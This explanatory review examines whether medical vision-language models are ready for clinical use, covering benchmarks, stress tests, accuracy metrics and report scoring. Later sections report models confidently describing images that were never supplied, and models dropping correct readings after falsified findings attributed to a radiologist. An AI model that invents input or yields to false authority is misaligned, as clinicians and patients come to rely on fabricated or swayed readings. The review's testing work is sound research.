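# Readiness of medical multimodal AI models for clinical use: evidence, explanation, integration and review

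## What medical multimodal models do and what readiness means

A medical multimodal model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that takes more than one kind of input, usually a medical image and text such as the reason for the examination, an earlier report or a clinical note. A vision-language model is a multimodal model that takes images and text and produces text. Its output may be a draft report for a radiologist to check and sign, an answer to a question about a scan, or an alert that a case looks urgent. Developers usually start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, and adapt it to many specific tasks.

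A shortage of radiologists gives hospitals a practical reason to be interested in these models. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) cite figures from the UK's Royal College of Radiologists showing that demand for imaging grew by 8% in 2024 while the radiologist workforce grew by 4.7%, and that the country lacks nearly a third of the consultant radiologists it needs. Their employer, Harrison.ai, develops AI to fill that gap. Readiness for clinical use concerns what a developer or hospital must prove before a model enters routine work.

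### From image and note to text

MedGemma, an open family of medical models from Google, is a convenient example because Google has published how its parts fit together. According to Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*, the software scales each image to 896 by 896 pixels, and an image encoder, a neural network that turns pixels into lists of numbers, converts it into 256 tokens. Tokens are the units a language model works with. In text, a token is a word or part of one. The text prompt, which holds the instruction and any clinical context, also becomes tokens. A decoder, which is a language model, takes both sets of tokens as one sequence and writes its output one token at a time.

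Between encoder and decoder sits a small network that maps the image features into the same numerical space as the words. *CWCD* (2026), a paper on chest X-ray reports, sets the procedure out formally. Call the mapped image features v, the prompt u, and the successive words of the report r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. At each step the decoder receives v, u and every word it has already written, and computes a probability for each possible next word. The probability of a whole report is then a product:

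P(r | v, u) = P(r₁ | v, u) × P(r₂ | v, u, r₁) × P(r₃ | v, u, r₁, r₂) × …

The formula shows how a fluent error can arise. Once the decoder has written "there is a small", the next word depends on those four words and the phrasing of the reports in the training data, as well as on the image. The basic procedure never checks the finished sentence against the image, so it can produce a hallucination, a statement that nothing in the input supports. Mehmood, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* that scores based on surface wording may miss hallucinations, because the false sentences read like true ones.

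A model that drafts reports usually receives more than one image. The system in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) takes a frontal chest radiograph, the reason for the examination, and the patient's most recent earlier radiograph with its report. It writes the two main parts of a radiology report: the findings, which describe what is visible, and the impression, which summarizes what the findings mean. The earlier report helps the model identify changes, but a mistake in it can carry over into the new draft.

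Three-dimensional scans and pathology slides require a further compromise. In *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, Sellergren, Gao and colleagues (2026) limit a CT or MRI query to 85 slices, sampled at even intervals if the scan has more, and a pathology slide to 126 randomly chosen patches. The decoder therefore receives no image of a small lesion that appears only on the omitted slices.

Training follows the same division of parts. For the original MedGemma, *MedGemma Technical Report* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes first tuning the encoder on more than 33 million medical images with matching text, then retraining the language model to work with the new encoder, and finally using reinforcement learning, which rewards better outputs. About 32.6 million of those images were patches cut from pathology slides, and all other types made up 635,000. Such totals can overstate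 how many patients a dataset covers. Millions of patches may come from far fewer independent patients, according to a review by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Beihang University, which Scientist Live summarised in *New scientific review gives medical imaging foundation models a clinical reality test* (2026).

### Uses and specialties

In *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models*, Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues (2026) sort the possible roles by their effect on the clinician's work. A model can direct that work by moving the most urgent-looking scans to the top of the list. It can assist by drafting a report or answering a question, such as whether there is fluid around the left lung. It can also replace part of the work by issuing a result that no clinician reviews. As of June 2026, they considered vision-language models not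 yet widely used in healthcare, and they took several of their examples from older kinds of software.

Much of the development is in radiology and pathology, because much of the work in those fields is reading images away from the patient. Researchers have also built models for photographs of the skin and retina, heart ultrasound, electrocardiograms and recordings of brain activity. Within radiology, Mall and colleagues report that most existing systems handle only one type of image, overwhelmingly the chest radiograph. *Trends and Trajectories in the Rise of Large Language Models in Radiology* (2025), a review of 67 studies, found that chest, general and cancer imaging were the most studied areas. The available data are probably part of the reason, since MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital, offers about 377,000 chest radiographs and their reports. A model that does well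 on chest radiographs may not do well on mammograms or pathology slides, where both the images and the ways of establishing the correct diagnosis differ.

### Five claims that need separate proof

To call a model ready is to make five claims at once:

1. The model is accurate on the patients for whom the hospital means to use it.
2. It is reliable: its answer stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the wording of the prompt, and its stated confidence drops where it is likely to be wrong.
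3. A clinician can check its explanations.
4. It works inside the hospital's own systems, at the speed the work requires.
5. Its use is ethically and legally acceptable.

Readiness can also be divided into the six principles of the FUTURE-AI guideline: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes the guideline, which 117 experts from 50 countries wrote. However readiness is divided, a model can do well on one part and poorly on another. The developers of MedGemma 1.5 report that changes to prompts sometimes shifted its benchmark scores significantly, so a high score with one wording does not establish that the model is reliable. Mehmood and colleagues observe that most systems cannot dependably link a sentence to the region of the image it describes, and that a heat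 map of where a model "attended" does not by itself explain why it gave its answer. None of the 13 well-known studies they examined reported how long the model took to respond or how many cases it could handle, which a hospital would need to know before connecting it to a busy reporting list.

A model can be ethically unacceptable even if its average accuracy is high. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues cite research in which vision-language models missed disease more often in patients from underserved groups, a difference that does not show up in a single overall figure. They add that it is still unsettled who is responsible for harm when a clinician acts on a model's wrong recommendation; the simplest default is to hold the clinician fully responsible.

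### Measuring accuracy

A model's accuracy is measured against a reference standard, the finding or diagnosis that evaluators take as correct, such as a biopsy result or the joint verdict of several radiologists. The choice of standard can change how accurate a model appears. MedGemma 1.5 scored 89.5 on one set of MIMIC-CXR radiographs and 41.5 on another. These are F1 scores on a 100-point scale, which combine the share of cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. For the first set, radiologists had reviewed the labels, and the evaluators left out any condition that the label marked as uncertain or did not mention. For the second, they kept the database's original labels and counted uncertain or unmentioned conditions as absent. The two sets also contain different patients, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. A hospital given only an "F1 on MIMIC-CXR"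 score would not know which set was used.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. A radiologist deciding how far to trust an alert needs a third measure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are true. This value depends on how common the disease is.

Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% reads 10,000 radiographs, 1% of which show the disease. It correctly flags 90 of the 100 radiographs that show the disease and wrongly flags 495 (5%) of the 9,900 that do not.

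| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alert | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is 90 divided by 585, or about 15%. More than five in six alerts are false, even though the model has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, the same model produces 900 true alerts and 450 false ones, so two in three are correct.

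In published models, the share of alerts that are correct depends on specificity and on how common the condition is. *Development and multicenter external validation of a deep learning model* (2026) describes software that looks for a hardened spinal ligament on ordinary chest radiographs. At an assumed prevalence of 1%, its developers expect it to find about 89 of the 100 cases in 10,000 radiographs and raise about 198 false alerts. That implies a specificity of 98%, with about 31% of alerts correct. At 95% specificity, only about 15% would be. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025) gives a positive predictive value of 50% to 61% for software that detects bleeding in the skull among unselected emergency patients, and higher values in groups where bleeding is common.

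Rare disease also inflates the negative predictive value, the share of "no alert" results that are correct. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026) describes an emergency-department sample of 346 chest radiographs, four of which showed a collapsed lung. The AI found three of the four, and its negative predictive value was 99.7%. A program that never raised an alert would have had a value of 98.8%.

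A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the findings it rates at 80% should be present. Calibration is difficult for vision-language models because their written findings don't come with probabilities. The MedGemma 1.5 team had to score yes-or-no answers when testing the model on CT and MRI scans because it produced text without probabilities. Unless the developer adds a confidence estimate, there is nothing to calibrate, and a hospital can't reduce false alerts by raising a confidence threshold.

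All these figures can fall when a model is used at a new hospital. Scanners, imaging habits and patients vary between hospitals, and a model may have learned patterns specific to the one that supplied its training data. Researchers often skip external validation, which means testing at hospitals that supplied no training data. Feng (2026), in *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence*, audited 177 studies of models that predict a clinical outcome from several kinds of data. Only 28% of the older studies, and an estimated 21% of those from 2025 and 2026, confirmed the advantage of combining sources on data from a different site, population or setting. Researchers checked calibration in only 16% of the older studies and an estimated 27% of the recent ones. Most of these models combine scans with structured records and write no text, so the findings apply to vision-language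 models only by analogy.

There is less evidence on models that diagnose from both images and patient text. In *Do Multimodal Vision-Language Models Enhance the Medical Diagnostic Process?*, Eauchai, Otálora González and colleagues (2026) screened 11,026 records for such studies, excluding report drafting and pathology, and kept 18. In the six studies that made the comparison, models given both types of input outperformed models given only one. The four studies that compared models with physicians had conflicting results. Several of the 18 studies tested 60 patients or fewer, and the reviewers judged most of the 18 to be at high risk of bias.

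### Why the finished device must be judged

Regulators treat the finished product with a stated medical purpose as the device, not the foundation model inside it. Foundation-model developers make the same distinction. Google DeepMind's *High-dimensional medical imaging* page calls MedGemma a starting point that developers must adapt and validate for each use, and says its raw outputs are not meant to directly inform diagnosis or treatment. Mall and colleagues state that Harrison.Rad 1.5, which drafts reports on X-rays and mammograms, is not a medical device and has no clearance for clinical use.

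The distinction has technical grounds. Harrison.ai serves its model through software that changes how the decoder picks words, to reduce hallucinations, and may also use other models to draft reports. Testing the model alone would miss the effects of these additions. A full model can also perform worse than one of its components. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) compared MedGemma with its image encoder on four sets of skin images, giving both the same list of possible diagnoses. The encoder alone did better on every set, by about 10 percentage points on average, which suggests that the full model failed to use information its encoder had extracted.

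The device also has to be judged for its intended use, meaning the task, patients, users and setting for which its maker offers it. Under *STARD 2015*, a reporting guideline for diagnostic tests, researchers should state the intended use because readers need it to interpret an accuracy figure. The 495 false alerts in the worked example do little harm if they only reorder a reading list, but a great deal if each one sends a patient for a CT scan. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues note that intended use is harder to define for vision-language models, because one model can draft a report, answer a question and suggest a treatment in the same session. The maker therefore has to say which of these tasks it offers and test those. The US Food and Drug Administration has suggested evaluating the final product rather than the foundation model alone, as Eglovitch reported in *FDA seeks feedback on framework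 for regulating GenAI devices* (2026).

### Kinds of evidence

The evidence that is easiest to gather comes from benchmarks, which are collections of test questions and stored images with known answers, and from stress tests, which alter the input to see whether the output remains sound. Blinded comparison, in which experts rate reports without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them, is closer to clinical judgement but still leaves out the clinician who will use the draft. Experiments on clinicians include that person, and some deliberately supply wrong advice to see who follows it. Explanations and connections to hospital software need separate tests.

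Evaluation on live patients can begin with shadow deployment, in which the model runs on current cases but the people treating them don't see its output. Hospitals can then let clinicians use the model, as Northwestern Medicine in Chicago has done with one that drafts reports, and measure what changes. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues think randomised trials may be necessary for systems that determine diagnosis or treatment. They are less strict about tools meant only to save clinicians time, though they regard randomisation as the surest way to show that a tool caused an improvement. They also want monitoring to continue after launch to detect harms too rare to appear in a trial. Few published studies get this far. In Feng's audit, none of the 177 studies had tested its model's predictions prospectively, even in shadow deployment, yet more than four in five claimed that the model could be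 clinically useful or would improve care.

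## Benchmark scores and stress tests

Developers can run a benchmark without patients or hospital software, so benchmark scores are usually the first evidence they publish. The scores are easy to compare across models, but it is harder to work out what produced them. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to find out by altering the questions and seeing how the models' answers change.

### How a benchmark is built and scored

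Most medical image benchmarks consist of exam-style questions, each with one or more images, a list of options and often a short description of the patient, called a vignette. For *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) took questions from Japan's licensing examinations for 11 health professions, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses. They extracted the questions, figures and official answers from the health ministry's published files, matched each figure to its question, and checked the results against the originals by hand. After dropping 93 questions without a usable official answer, they had 12,484 from the five most recent years available, including 2,579 with images.

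Usually a script compares the model's chosen option with the answer key, and accuracy is the share of matches. Random guessing gets 20% on questions with five options and 50% on yes-or-no questions, so a score of 60% is three times chance on five-option questions but only 10 points above chance on yes-or-no questions.

*A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) introduces RadM-Bench, a set of 720 radiology cases for which a model must list five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. Because the answers are free text, two radiologists, who did not know which model had answered, gave each diagnosis up to 3 points for how specific and complete it was. A first-place diagnosis keeps all its points, a second-place one keeps 80%, and so on down to 20% for fifth place. The score for the case is the highest of the five results. A complete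 diagnosis in second place therefore earns 2.4, more than a partial one in first place, which earns 2. All ten models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, averaged below 1.5 out of 3.

Developers often average many benchmarks into one score, which can hide large differences. Hu, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sage-Med*, compared their own model with 77 others. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol averaged 71.5% over 45 public benchmarks. It scored 86.2% on college-level questions about medical figures, but 23.0% when classifying ear diseases from photographs in a private hospital collection. The 68 models that accept images averaged 68.9% on text-only benchmarks and 44.6% on those that test image understanding. The two sets of benchmarks use different questions, so difficulty may explain part of the gap. To find out what the image contributes, researchers have to change the image and keep the question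 the same.

### Five changes to the input

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research stress-tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They mainly used two sets of illustrated clinical questions from the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. They ran five tests that altered the input, and separately audited the models' written reasoning.

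The first test removed the image from every question. The second removed it from only 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image, often because the text asked for little more than the diagnosis. The third shuffled the options on those 175 questions. The fourth replaced wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. For the fifth, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct.

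| Change to the input | Questions | GPT-5, before → after (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Image removed, NEJM | 743 | 80.9 → 67.6 | 80.0 → 65.0 |
| 1. Image removed, JAMA | 1,141 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 74.9 |
| 2. Image removed, image-dependent questions | 175 | 66.3 → 37.7 | 67.4 → 37.1 |
| 3. Options reordered, no image | 175 | 37.7 → 32.0 | 37.1 → 33.1 |
| 3. Options reordered, with image | 175 | 66.3 → 70.9 | 67.4 → 70.3 |
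| 4. All four wrong options replaced, no image | 175 | 37.7 → 20.0 | 37.1 → 17.1 |
| 4. All four wrong options replaced, with image | 175 | 66.3 → 90.9 | 67.4 → 92.6 |
| 5. Image swapped | 40 | 83.3 → 51.7 | 80.8 → 47.5 |

When the images were removed, GPT-5 lost 13 points on the NEJM questions and fewer than 4 on the JAMA questions. Differences between the benchmarks account for much of that gap. Gu and colleagues asked clinicians to rate several benchmarks on ten features, such as how many reasoning steps a question takes and whether the text alone is enough to answer it. The clinicians rated the NEJM set high on both reasoning and visual demand, but judged most JAMA questions solvable from the text. A high JAMA score is therefore weak evidence that a model can read images.

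**Image-dependent questions.** GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the image, nearly twice the 20% expected by chance. With 175 questions, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so luck does not explain the score. A model that reliably answered 22% of the questions and guessed the rest at random would score about the same. The older GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it mostly refused to answer, which was sensible but was scored as an error. The prompts also told every model to reply only with an option, which discouraged the others from reporting that the image was missing.

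Reordering the answer options produced the weakest of the five results. GPT-5 answered ten fewer of 175 questions correctly without the image and eight more with it. Gu and colleagues suggest that the gain may be random variation but treat the loss as a sign that the model had learned where correct answers tend to appear. The two changes are similar in size, so both call for similar caution. With the image present, as it would be in a hospital, four of the five models tested held steady or improved, while o4-mini fell from 58.9% to 55.4%.

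Without the image, GPT-5's advantage over chance shrank as more of the original wrong options were replaced, and disappeared once all four had been replaced. Its guesses had therefore depended on that particular set of options. The original wrong options may have helped give away the right one, or the model may have seen the same set during training. With the image, irrelevant options made the questions much easier, as they would for a person.

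In a variant of this test, Gu and colleagues replaced one wrong option with the word "Unknown". A cautious model with no image should choose "Unknown", but GPT-5's accuracy rose to 42.9%, which suggests that it ruled out that option and chose among the rest.

**Image swapped.** GPT-5's score fell by nearly 32 points, which looks like the most damaging result. Gu and colleagues attribute such falls to learned associations between images and answers, but they acknowledge that the new images may be harder to read. GPT-5 must also have followed the new image on many questions, because it still scored 51.7%. If it had ignored the images and kept its original answers, it could have scored at most 17%, since the swap made 83% of those answers wrong. Testing physicians on the same 40 altered questions would show how much of the drop came from harder images.

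Developers have since released successors to the leading models in these tests. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a rerun. It repeated the image-removal test on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, using six benchmarks, three of them medical or biological. Without images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy, and the medical benchmarks were among the easiest to answer. Newer models have replaced those too, so the size of the effect in current models remains uncertain.

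### When a correct guess is legitimate

When a benchmark question includes a detailed vignette, a model may be able to answer correctly without the image by using sound clinical knowledge. A doctor who reads that a patient has a fever and a productive cough will likewise suspect pneumonia before seeing the radiograph. Accuracy without the image therefore does not prove that a model is relying on improper shortcuts.

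Xun and colleagues separated the image's contribution from the text's by asking 20 models every question that had an image twice, once with the image and once without. They sorted the pairs of answers into four groups: right both times, right only with the image, right only without it, and wrong both times. The net benefit of the image is the share right only with it minus the share right only without it. This figure can be small even when the image changes many answers. For Hulu-Med 4B, a small medical model, the image corrected 8.3% of answers and made 8.0% wrong, for a net benefit of 0.3 points.

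How much images helped the commercial models depended heavily on the examination. Images raised their accuracy by 5.7 percentage points on the physicians' questions and by 39.8 points on those for public health nurses. Nearly all the nurses' images were charts, tables and similar figures, whose contents the text did not repeat. The physicians' questions tended to use scans, and their vignettes often contained enough information for a diagnosis. Across all professions, the commercial models answered 68.1% of the radiology questions correctly without the image, and adding it raised their accuracy by only 9.2 points.

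This supports the defence of correct guesses where the vignette is informative, but not on the 175 image-dependent NEJM questions, where the text gives a clinician almost nothing to reason from. The defence also matters less to a hospital that already has the patient's history, because the hospital would be buying the model for what it adds by looking at the image. On many benchmarks, that contribution is a small part of the score.

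RadM-Bench offers some reassurance. Adding key images to the clinical history improved all ten models' scores, by 20% to 139%. The models had to name the diagnosis without a list of options that could have hinted at the answer.

### Describing images that are not there

Asadi and colleagues also wrote 200 questions that refer to an image, covering medicine and other subjects, and sent them to models without attaching any images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When prompts included the extra instructions that evaluators commonly add, most models did so in 90% to 100% of cases. Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage, in which a model describes an input that was never provided, and use "hallucination" for adding unsupported details to a real input.

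The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a non-existent chest radiograph, brain MRI, electrocardiogram, pathology slide and skin photograph, 200 times each. "Normal" was a common answer, but the model diagnosed disease more often overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If an image failed to upload in a hospital, a model behaving this way could still return an urgent finding.

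Software around the model can guard against answers about missing images by checking that an image has arrived before requesting a reading. Many of the test questions also assumed that an image was present, for example by asking what type of fracture was visible, and a general-purpose assistant may tend to accept its user's assumptions. But answering without an image makes benchmark scores harder to interpret, because such an answer can look exactly like one based on an image.

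GPT-5.1 scored lower on most types of question when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without telling it. They infer that the model picks up hidden patterns in the questions only when it behaves as though it can see the image. It may also answer more cautiously once told to guess. Either way, benchmark designers who ask a model to guess so they can screen out questions that can be answered from the text alone will miss some of them.

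### Shortcuts and contamination

Shortcut learning means getting the right answer from a clue that happens to accompany it in the data, instead of from the evidence the question is meant to test. Asadi and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small language model that cannot process images on the public questions from ReXVQA, a very large set of multiple-choice questions about chest radiographs, with the radiographs removed. On ReXVQA's private test questions, the model beat every leading multimodal model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

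The small model had trained on more than half a million questions from the same source. The radiologists had no such practice and, as far as anyone knows, neither did the leading models. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how the leading models reach their answers. It does show that the wording of ReXVQA questions contains enough clues for a model to outscore radiologists without seeing the images, so a high score on that benchmark cannot by itself prove that a model reads radiographs well.

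Contamination is a separate problem, in which the test questions, or the cases behind them, were in the model's training data. Many medical benchmarks draw on public websites and journals that developers also collect for training. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the dataset in the prompt raised accuracy significantly, as one would expect if the models had been trained on it. Outsiders can rarely confirm contamination because the companies don't publish their training data.

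Comparing a model's scores on public and unpublished cases is an indirect way to check whether it saw the public cases in training. Half of RadM-Bench comes from Eurorad, a public website of teaching cases, and half from the routine work of a Chinese hospital. OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.14 out of 3 on the public cases and 0.79 on the hospital ones, which is consistent with prior exposure. InternVL3-78B, a Chinese model, did better on the hospital cases, averaging 0.75 compared with 0.48 on the public ones. Language does not seem to explain o3's lower score on the hospital cases, because translating their histories into English lowered every model's score. But the two halves also differ in their patients, diseases and types of scan, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of prior exposure.

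One proposed remedy is to delete the questions that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues tested three models on three benchmarks and removed any question that at least one model got right this way. Only about a quarter of the questions remained. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of difficult medical questions, GPT-5.1's score fell from 65.5% to 41.1%.

The method overcorrects, though. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 49% of questions, so the filter would remove about half the questions from even a perfect benchmark. The remaining questions are also those where the text led the models to a wrong answer. That probably explains why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered version of a microscopy benchmark, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Asadi and colleagues say the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models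 that took part in the filtering.

Keeping the questions secret is a sounder defence against contamination. *Sage-Med* tested models on unpublished cases from 14 hospitals and institutions, which no model could have memorised from the web. On the 11 scores for which every rival had a result, GPT-6.2 Sol averaged 51.2% and the team's own model 57.7%. These averages are lower than those on the public benchmarks, but the tasks also differ, so the gap does not measure contamination. The team also had an interest in how its own model did.

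### When text contradicts the image

In practice a model usually has both an image and text, and the text is sometimes wrong. A clerk may attach another patient's history, or an old diagnosis may stay in the record. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, created such conflicts using 1,000 cases from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest radiographs from Boston. The models only had to classify each case as normal or abnormal. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time when the image and text matched, but 18% of the time when the text came from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 83% to 17%.

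Other results from the same study help explain the collapse. GPT-5 also scored 83% when given the text alone, and 67% when given the image alone. A model that ignored the image would get the mismatched cases wrong as often as it got the matched cases right from the text alone, so it would score 17%, almost the same as GPT-5's 18%. In this experiment, the radiograph had almost no influence on the answer when the text was present.

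Following the text can be reasonable, since it was the better guide for these models and a good source should usually outweigh a poor one. Restrepo and colleagues describe the text in some places as the patient's clinical history and in others as the radiology report. Following a report would be far less surprising than following a history, because a report states what a radiologist saw. In either case, the danger for a hospital is that a model meant to provide a fresh reading of the image may only repeat what is already in the record.

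The two commercial models performed better when the text was merely irrelevant. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five invented reports of earlier imaging of other parts of the body, such as a knee radiograph or a brain scan. GPT-5 fell from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro from 86% to 85%, while the open model MedGemma 1.5 fell from 85% to 71%. MedGemma 1.5 was also much less consistent than the commercial models when the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. These results all concern a single yes-or-no decision on chest radiographs, and how much models rely on the image or the text could differ for CT, MRI or other specialties.

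*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports a small pilot on whether a model would abandon a correct reading when contradicted. The researchers gave four of Anthropic's Claude models 20 yes-or-no radiology questions and recorded each answer. They then supplied a false finding, either as the output of an image-analysis tool that the model could choose to call or as a sentence attributed to a radiologist. Claude Opus 5, the highest tier tested, gave 13 correct answers that could be challenged in both ways. It abandoned one after the tool's false finding and 10 after the one attributed to a radiologist.

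The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but its cause is unclear. The radiologist's claim appeared as ordinary text in the conversation, while the tool's came as structured data and only if the model requested it. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the claim's supposed author from that of its format. They also stopped after 20 of a planned 251 cases. Deferring to a radiologist is often reasonable because the radiologist is often right, but a model that defers this easily is a poor safeguard against a radiologist's mistakes, which is one of the main reasons for wanting a second reader.

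### Difficult cases from practice

The studies so far mostly alter existing exam questions or public datasets. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, instead gathered 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic and mostly with radiographs, and used them to test seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They used the ordinary consumer versions at the highest reasoning settings. The reference standard for each case was the reported imaging, any findings at surgery, and the treatment that worked. An orthopaedic surgeon graded all 224 answers, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades.

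Only 47 answers (21%) passed. The best systems passed 8 of the 32 cases and the worst passed 5, a difference that chance could easily explain. All seven systems failed the same 11 cases, often by missing the same finding. One typical error was to report only the first abnormality found. For example, only two systems identified both fractures on a radiograph that showed two. The failed answers contained no expressions of doubt or requests for a better image.

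The question format also affected the results. Six of the cases appeared twice, once with answer options and once without. In 16 of the 42 paired results, the system passed one version and failed the other. In another multiple-choice case, the researchers wrote a history that conflicted with the image. All seven systems chose the correct option, but three of them had misread the image, and an automatic script would have given those three full marks.

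The researchers chose cases that they expected a model relying on familiar patterns to fail, so the 21% pass rate does not measure everyday performance. No physicians attempted the cases, so it is unknown how many a good doctor would have passed. Each system's grade on a case is based on a single response. The same surgeon selected the cases, wrote the options and did the first round of grading, and most of the panel were orthopaedic specialists. Some of the wrong options were mistakes that the systems had already made in free-text answers, which may help explain why most of the systems chose the same wrong option on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases.

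The authors also have a commercial interest. They run the benchmark and may charge AI developers for testing on its 28 unpublished cases, which is easier to sell if every leading product fails the test. They report no funding from the companies whose products they tested. Despite these objections, the results support a narrower conclusion, that recent commercial systems can miss important findings on real radiographs without any sign of uncertainty. Different systems can also miss the same findings, so checking one product against another gives less protection than it appears to.

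### What a benchmark can rule out

Benchmarks are more useful for disproving a claim about a model than for proving one. If a model does badly on clear, correctly labelled examples of its intended task, a hospital has good reason to reject it without further testing. If its score barely changes when the images are removed, the score is not evidence that it can read images.

Poor scores on image questions should also be checked for causes other than weak image interpretation. The specialised medical models that Xun and colleagues tested did no better than chance when the answer options were pictures. Most of those models also did badly on the text-only questions, so weak Japanese may have contributed.

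A good score is weaker evidence, partly because skill at one task may not carry over to another. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 14 points on the NEJM questions, yet Gu and colleagues found it slightly worse at writing chest radiograph reports. On a measure of how well the findings in a draft match those in the radiologist's report, GPT-5 scored 0.140, GPT-4o scored 0.153, and MedVersa, a model built for medical images, scored 0.273. Exam results would therefore have been a poor guide for a hospital choosing a model to draft reports.

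Most benchmarks also use images that someone has already picked out because they show the problem. Their scores therefore don't measure whether a model can find the right slice among hundreds, which is much of what a radiologist does. RadM-Bench tested this by giving models the full CT or MRI series instead of the key images a radiologist had selected. At the full frame rate, all eight models that could process the series did worse, by 5% to 31%.

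A hospital can learn more from the method by applying it to its own unpublished cases, chosen to reflect its usual patients and the intended task. Running each case with the image, without it, and with another patient's text would show how much the image improves the model's answers and how easily mismatched text misleads it. A small set of cases would give imprecise scores. If GPT-5's 66.3% had come from 40 questions instead of 175, the margin of error would have been about 15 points either way, too wide to separate most of the models in these studies.

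## Expert comparison of AI reports with radiologists' reports

A radiology report has no single correct version, so a script cannot mark it the way it marks a multiple-choice exam. Two radiologists who see the same things on a chest radiograph may write very different reports, one describing every normal structure and the other writing only "No acute cardiothoracic abnormality". They may also use different terms for the same finding or express the same doubt in different words. Mistakes also differ in seriousness. A draft that leaves out an old, healed rib fracture usually does no harm, while one that leaves out a collapsed lung can be dangerous.

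Anyone who scores draft reports therefore has to decide which differences matter. Developers mostly leave this to software, which can score thousands of reports at little cost. Specialists can instead rate the reports blind, but this is slower.

### Scoring reports by software

Automatic metrics usually compare a draft with a reference report that a radiologist wrote for the same examination. The simplest metrics count shared words. CheXbert F1 and RadGraph F1 are designed to compare clinical content instead. For CheXbert F1, a program identifies which conditions from a fixed list each report mentions as present. The full list has 14 labels, but evaluators often count only five: atelectasis (partial lung collapse), an enlarged heart, consolidation (airspaces filled with fluid or pus), edema (fluid in the lung tissue) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung).

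Precision is the share of the draft's findings that also appear in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's findings that also appear in the draft. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference reports an enlarged heart, a pleural effusion and edema, and the draft reports an enlarged heart, a pleural effusion, consolidation and atelectasis. Two findings match, so precision is 2/4 (50%), recall is 2/3 (67%) and F1 is 0.57. The missed edema and the two added findings count only as mismatches, regardless of how much each would matter to the patient. The labels also don't record which side the effusion is on.

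To calculate RadGraph F1, software picks out the anatomical terms and observations in each report, marks each observation as present or absent, and links related terms. The score depends on how many of these items match, so it is sensitive to wording. For example, a reference might describe the heart size and mediastinal contours as normal (the mediastinum is the central part of the chest), while the draft reads "Normal cardiomediastinal silhouette". In a simplified count, the reference has five terms (heart, size, mediastinal, contours, normal) and the draft has three, of which only "normal" matches. Precision is 33%, recall is 20% and F1 is 0.25, although the two descriptions mean the same thing.

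Mall and colleagues give a starker example from their work on Harrison.Rad 1.5. For a neck radiograph showing a worn spine, MedGemma answered "Cervical spondylosis", which was correct and which their clinician reviewer accepted. For a shoulder injury, it answered that the image did not allow a conclusion. Both answers scored zero on RadGraph F1 and 0.819 on BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. Mall and colleagues chose such examples to argue for their own metric, so the examples show that the two existing metrics can score a correct answer and a non-answer the same, but not how often this happens.

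### Same findings, different wording

In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much automatic scores depend on the style of the reference report. Nine openly available models wrote the findings sections for four public collections of chest radiographs. OpenAI's o3 then rewrote the radiologists' reference reports in up to 12 ways, such as shortening the normal findings, substituting near-synonyms or arranging the text under anatomical headings. The researchers also used o3 to reject any version that changed the clinical content. Thirteen radiologists checked 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports and found a major discrepancy in only six.

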